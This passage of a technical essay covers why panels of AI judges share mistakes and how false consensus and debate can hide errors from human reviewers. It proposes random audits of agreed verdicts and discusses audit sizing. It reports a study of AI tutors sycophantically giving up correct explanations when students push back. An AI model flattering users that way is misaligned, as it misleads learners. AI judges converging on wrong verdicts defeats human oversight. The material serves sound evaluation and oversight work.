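n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ̄]

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same cases. For this panel φ̄ was 0.391, so

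n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

As the number of judges k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ̄, or about 2.6, so adding more judges of the same kind would never make the panel worth three independent votes.

Using models from different companies didn't help much. Their average correlation was 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same company. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Telling the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

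Of the 51 shared failures, 29 were false consensus, in which all nine judges chose the same wrong label. These were 9.1% of the 319 pairs on which the panel was unanimous. In the other 22, each judge chose one of three labels, and the judges split between the two wrong ones. A unanimity rule would have sent those 22 pairs to a human reviewer, but every verdict the reviewer read in the record would have been wrong.

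Unanimity was still a useful signal. The majority label was right on 90.9% of the unanimous pairs and 63.1% of the split pairs. A reviewer who received every split pair would have seen 251 of the majority's 280 errors, but would have had to review 681 pairs. A protocol that escalates only a few percent of its cases is unlikely to catch most of its errors this way.

Some of the "errors" in this study were probably defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes.

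It is less clear why models share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated a cheap judge's errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, similar training, reluctance to give top marks and scoring conventions missing from the instructions, but its data can't distinguish between them. Unwritten conventions are the easiest to deal with, since someone can add them to the instructions.

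### False consensus in DREAM

Ban and colleagues measured false consensus in DREAM, the two-agent system for labelling search results. They took 651 cases where the agents had agreed in round one and made the agents continue for five rounds instead of stopping.

| Round | Cases still agreed | Agreed label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 651 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 628 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 626 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 626 | 5.1% |
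| 5 | 625 | 5.1% |

Ban and colleagues think a second exchange of arguments exposes simple mistakes, while further rounds push the agents toward wrongly labeling unclear cases "irrelevant". The drop in errors at round two is only about eight cases, so chance may have contributed. After five rounds of debate, the error rate was back where it started.

In the full run, the agents agreed on 112,566 labels. If the 5.0% error rate carries over, about 5,600 of these are wrong, though with a sample of 651, sampling error alone could put the number between roughly 4,100 and 7,900. The 5.0% rate is a better match than the 3.9% rate at round two because DREAM normally stops as soon as the agents agree, and they settled 104,438 of these cases in round one. Even the 3.9% rate would mean about 4,400 wrong labels, more than the 4,056 cases that went to people. By comparison, DREAM's reviewers probably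 corrected about 2,100 labels that the original AI adjudicator would have got wrong.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests an even higher error rate. Before Ban and colleagues swapped the agents' starting positions, the agents labelled 269 of the 676 agreed cases relevant. The experts found only 212 relevant passages in the full set of 700, so at least 57 of the agreed labels (8%) must have been wrong. That is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 5%.

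On the test set, the agents wrongly accepted about 8% of irrelevant passages but wrongly rejected fewer than 2% of relevant ones. If the full run was similar, several thousand of the 29,824 passages that DREAM added to the benchmark as relevant don't support the answer, and search engines will get credit for finding them.

### Debate can hide the warning signs

Debate may remove the disagreement that would send a case to a human tie-breaker. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), debate removed nearly all disagreement within one round, and by round three every wrong decision was unanimous. A tie-breaker who received only split decisions would then have seen none of the panel's mistakes. Replacing one agent's vote with a verifier's vote corrected some errors before the debate but none afterwards, because no votes were close enough for it to change the result.

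The agents' arguments contributed little to the collapse in disagreement. Just asking the agents to answer again, or showing them one another's labels, produced most of the same effect. Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence that a good reason persuaded any of the agents.

Pressure to agree can make the result worse. Carro and colleagues compared four ways for panels of AI judges to reach a decision after reading a debate. Accuracy was lowest when the judges had to deliberate until they agreed. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied what agents were told about their relationships, such as how much they trusted each other. Some teams then reached consensus more often, but a smaller share of their agreed answers was correct. The effect depended on the models, the questions and the kind of relationship.

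Convergence can be a sign that discussion has corrected real mistakes. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), a study of AI agents labelling text, discussions that left fewer conflicting labels also improved accuracy more. The number of conflicts before the discussion didn't predict the improvement. However, a team that looks only at the final labels can't tell whether discussion corrected mistakes in a particular case.

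A simple precaution is to save each agent's verdict before the debate starts. If agent B first failed a reply and later joined the other two in passing it, the software can mark the case as settled by debate. This wouldn't work for DREAM, whose agents start on opposite sides by design. But DREAM could mark the 8,126 cases that its agents settled only in round two.

### More agreement without more accuracy

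A team whose AI judges disagree too often might reasonably clarify its scoring guide. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested an automated way to do this. Five AI judges scored news summaries, and an AI editor rewrote the parts of the guide that the judges had disagreed on most. The editor saw the judges' reasons but no human scores.

The rewriting raised agreement among the judges from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646. Their rank correlation with human experts went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change too small to distinguish from zero. When the editor instead rewrote the same number of less disputed clauses, the judges agreed with one another no more than before, but their correlation with the experts was 0.516, a difference that could also be due to chance. On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of everyday chat, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind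 of agreement.

Han and Kim suggest that an editor without human labels can make an ambiguous clause precise but can't know which meaning people intended. For example, an AI editor could settle the museum's question about "complete" replies by writing that they don't need a last-entry time. The judges would then stop disagreeing about this, so the clerk would lose the chance to correct their verdicts. If the manager had always wanted last-entry times included, the judges would now agree on the wrong answer in cases that a person would have reviewed. The manager can avoid this by choosing the meaning herself.

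Several other studies found that AI judges agreed with each other much more than with people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges comparing answers about community health had a kappa of 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with human raters. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the causes of pupils' mistakes in maths tutoring sessions. Their alpha with one another was 0.77, but their majority label had a kappa of 0.57 with the human reference labels, slightly below the best single model's 0.60.

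The most extreme case is in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026). GPT-4o labelled 825 utterances twice, each time with a persona based on a different human expert. The two versions disagreed on only 110, which then went to a debate meant to settle them. Overall accuracy against the experts' consensus was 41.3%, and accuracy on the disputed utterances was 21.8%. These figures imply that more than half of the 715 labels the two versions agreed on from the start were wrong. Even a perfect tie-breaker for the 110 disputes would have raised overall accuracy to only about 52%.

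On some tasks, however, a unanimous panel is trustworthy. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven AI judges decided whether a model's answer meant the same as a reference answer. Two people checked 400 conversations without seeing the judges' votes. Their final verdict matched the panel's on 94.8% of the split cases and 99.1% of the unanimous ones, or about one false consensus in 111 unanimous cases. Comparing two answers requires much less interpretation than deciding what counts as a good summary, and the judges had the correct answer in front of them. A team can't assume that a low rate of false consensus on one task will carry over to another.

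### The bias from checking only disputes

False consensus also distorts measurements of accuracy. Suppose a team tests a new model against 1,000 old labels of uncertain quality. The model and the old labels agree on 900 cases. People review the other 100 and side with the model on 60. The team counts the 900 unreviewed cases as correct, adds the 60 and reports that the model is 96% accurate.

But suppose the model and the old labels were both wrong on 30 of the agreed cases. The model was then right on 870 agreed cases and 60 disputed ones, so its true accuracy is 93%. The old labels would also look more accurate than they are, at 94% instead of 91%.

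| | Cases | Model counted as right | Model actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 900 | 900 | 870 |
| Disputed | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 (96%) | 930 (93%) |

Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, this method always errs in the model's favour. Before the review, the model's score is its 90% agreement with the old labels. Reviewing a disputed case can only raise that score or leave it unchanged, and nobody checks the agreed cases for shared errors that should lower it. The bias is larger for a model that has learned from the old labels and repeats their mistakes, so the method can rank the wrong model first.

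Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect existing one, then use a third test, called the resolver, only on patients for whom the first two disagree. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed the available methods and reported that experts generally advise against discrepancy analysis because its estimates are biased. They say more research is needed to establish whether a modified version, which also applies the resolver to some of the patients on whom the tests agree, removes enough of the bias.

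Researchers still use the old method. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports further tests on 62 conflicting results from a kit that detects infections in spinal fluid. After these tests, the kit's agreement with the comparison tests on positive samples rose to 95.3%. In one case, the kit's result was negative and the comparison test's was positive. A third test was also negative, so the researchers reclassified the kit's result from a false negative to a true negative. They had no similar procedure for infections that both original tests had missed.

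Tai, Chung and colleagues handled the same problem more carefully in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026). They also ran a third test on samples where the first two tests disagreed, but reported those results separately and left the main agreement figures unchanged. They didn't use the third test to decide which of the first two was wrong, because only the conflicting samples had received it.

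AI researchers can make the same mistake when they correct a benchmark. When Atasoy and colleagues rechecked their news summaries, they reviewed only those where the two models and the original label didn't all agree. If all three had the same wrong label, both models were still marked correct.

### How large an audit has to be

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the cases on which the agents agree. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose suspicious-looking cases will overestimate the error rate, and those who choose convenient ones will probably underestimate it.

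In the earlier example, the museum's staff rechecked 100 replies on which the agents had agreed and overturned four verdicts. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, so between about 15 and 93 of the 950 agreed verdicts could be wrong. A larger sample narrows the range. The table uses the Wilson method, which remains reliable when errors are rare, and assumes an observed error rate of 4% in each audit.

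| Agreed cases checked | Found wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.1–13.5% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.6–9.8% |
| 400 | 16 | 2.5–6.4% |
| 1,500 | 60 | 3.1–5.1% |

To plan an audit in advance, a team can use the approximation

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected error rate and E is the acceptable margin. For a 4% rate and a margin of two percentage points, n is about 370. To halve the margin, the team has to check four times as many cases.

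If an audit of n checks finds no errors, the panel's true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 100 checks, that is 3%, or about 28 of the museum's 950 replies.

The total number of agreed cases hardly affects the calculation unless the sample includes a large share of them, so large projects can audit very cheaply. At DREAM's 12.5 cents per case, auditing 400 of its agreed labels would have cost about $50, a tenth of what Ban and colleagues spent on disputes.

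Auditors' mistakes are a bigger problem when checking agreed cases than when breaking ties. Suppose the agents are wrong on 4% of agreed cases and an auditor is wrong on 3% of whatever she checks. She will correctly overturn about 3.9% of the verdicts and wrongly overturn another 2.9%, so she will measure an error rate of 6.8% instead of 4%. Having a second person review every overturned verdict removes most of the wrong overturns and adds only a few reviews.

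Auditors also shouldn't know that the agents agreed. People often give up their own answer when a unanimous panel disagrees with it, so an auditor who knows that three agents agree may approve their mistakes. The museum could mix audited replies with disputed ones and hide the verdicts on both, so that the clerk doesn't know which kind she is judging.

### An audit of AI tutors

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested whether AI tutors abandon a correct explanation when a student pushes back, for example by insisting that her notes support a misconception or by asking the tutor not to tell her she is wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the tutors and also judged whether each tutor was "sycophantic", meaning that it had given in.

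The judges disagreed on 530 of the 4,529 usable responses. The researchers reviewed all 530 and ruled 520 sycophantic. They also audited 100 randomly chosen cases on which the judges had agreed. Two were unusable, and the researchers overturned the judges' verdict in 10 of the other 98 (10.2%). In all 10, both judges had passed a response that the researchers considered sycophantic.

The published sycophancy rate of 14.1% includes the 10 overturned verdicts but is not adjusted for similar errors among the agreed cases that nobody checked. The judges agreed on a pass in roughly 3,900 cases. If 10.2% of those were wrong, about 400 sycophantic responses were missing from the count, and the true rate was about 23%. The audit was small, so the rate could plausibly be from 19% to 29%, but even the low end is well above 14.1%. Kasneci and Kasneci do warn that disagreement between the judges is only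 a lower bound on the uncertainty.

The reviews of disputed cases, by contrast, added very little to a simple rule of counting a response as sycophantic whenever the judges disagreed. That rule would have matched the researchers on 520 of the 530 disputes. Most disputes arose because Claude was stricter, flagging 634 responses while GPT-5.2 flagged only 120. The researchers improved on the rule only 10 times in 530 reviews, but found another 10 errors in just 98 audits. They couldn't have known this in advance, but after reviewing the first 100 disputes, they could have seen the pattern and spent more of their time on agreed cases.

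The researchers may simply have applied a stricter standard than the judges. They found sycophancy in 98% of the disputes, and a stricter standard would also have made them overturn more of the agreed passes. Warm, tactful corrections are hard to distinguish from giving in, so another team might have overturned fewer.

### Dividing a fixed human budget

Suppose the museum can do 100 human reviews for each batch of 1,000 replies. If the only aim is to correct as many verdicts as possible, the clerk should usually start with the disputes. With the earlier figures, reviewing 50 disputes corrects 12 or 13 verdicts, while auditing 50 agreed verdicts at a 4% error rate corrects only two.

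Auditing agreed verdicts becomes more useful than reviewing disputes when a rule or another model can settle disputes nearly as well as people can. Each reviewed dispute corrects h − m verdicts on average, where h is the reviewer's accuracy and m is the accuracy of the rule or model she replaces. Each audit corrects, on average, about as many verdicts as the false-consensus rate, if the auditor recognises the errors. Audits are therefore the better use of time when the false-consensus rate is higher than h − m.

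DREAM's figures show how easily this could happen, assuming that crowdworkers are right on 92% of disputes and 5% of the agreed labels are wrong.

| AI adjudicator's accuracy on disputes | Corrections from reviewing 4,056 disputes | Corrections from auditing 4,056 agreed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,109 | about 200 |
| 80% | 487 | about 200 |
| 90% | 81 | about 200 |

An AI adjudicator would break even if it were right on 87% of disputes. If stronger models reach that level, it would make sense to let them settle the disputes and have people audit the cases where the agents agree, along with a sample of the models' rulings.

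A team might instead want to know how accurate its full set of verdicts is. For that purpose, most of the reviews should go to agreed cases, because there are so many more of them. A standard result in survey sampling is that each group's share of the reviews should be proportional to

N × √[p(1 − p)]

where N is the size of the group and p is the error rate in it. For the museum's 950 agreed replies, with 4% wrong, this comes to 186. For the 50 disputed replies, with the majority wrong on 40%, it is 24. So about 88 of the 100 reviews should be audits. A museum that used all 100 on correcting verdicts would make a very different choice from one that wanted the best estimate of its accuracy.

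A reasonable compromise is to review all 50 disputes and audit 50 agreed replies. Fifty audits are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but the museum can combine audits across batches as long as the agents, instructions and kinds of question stay the same. If eight of the 200 replies audited over four batches had errors, the 95% interval for the error rate among agreed replies would be 2.0–7.7%.

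The museum can also check more of the agreed cases that seem risky, such as those in which an agent changed its verdict during the debate. It then has to weight the results. Suppose the agents agreed from the start on 800 replies and reached agreement by debate on 150. The clerk checks 50 from each group and finds one error in the first and six in the second. The estimated number of errors is

800 × 1/50 + 150 × 6/50 = 16 + 18 = 34

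or 3.6% of the 950 agreed replies. Simply dividing the seven errors by the 100 checks would give 7%, nearly twice as much. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of online discussions about AI companions, used a similar mixed sample. Three models labelled the posts, and a researcher who couldn't see their labels then coded 125 posts, deliberately including extra ones on which the models had disagreed. The researcher and the models agreed on about 87% of the labels. Because disputed posts were overrepresented, that figure probably understates agreement across the whole collection.

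Since agents tend to make the same mistakes for the same reasons, finding one error in an audit can help auditors find many others. If the clerk discovers that all three agents missed the footnote about special exhibitions, the museum can recheck every reply that mentions an exhibition. After telling the agents to read footnotes, it can run the panel again and audit a new random sample. It needs a new sample because it can't tell from the replies that revealed the problem whether the agents have started making a different mistake.
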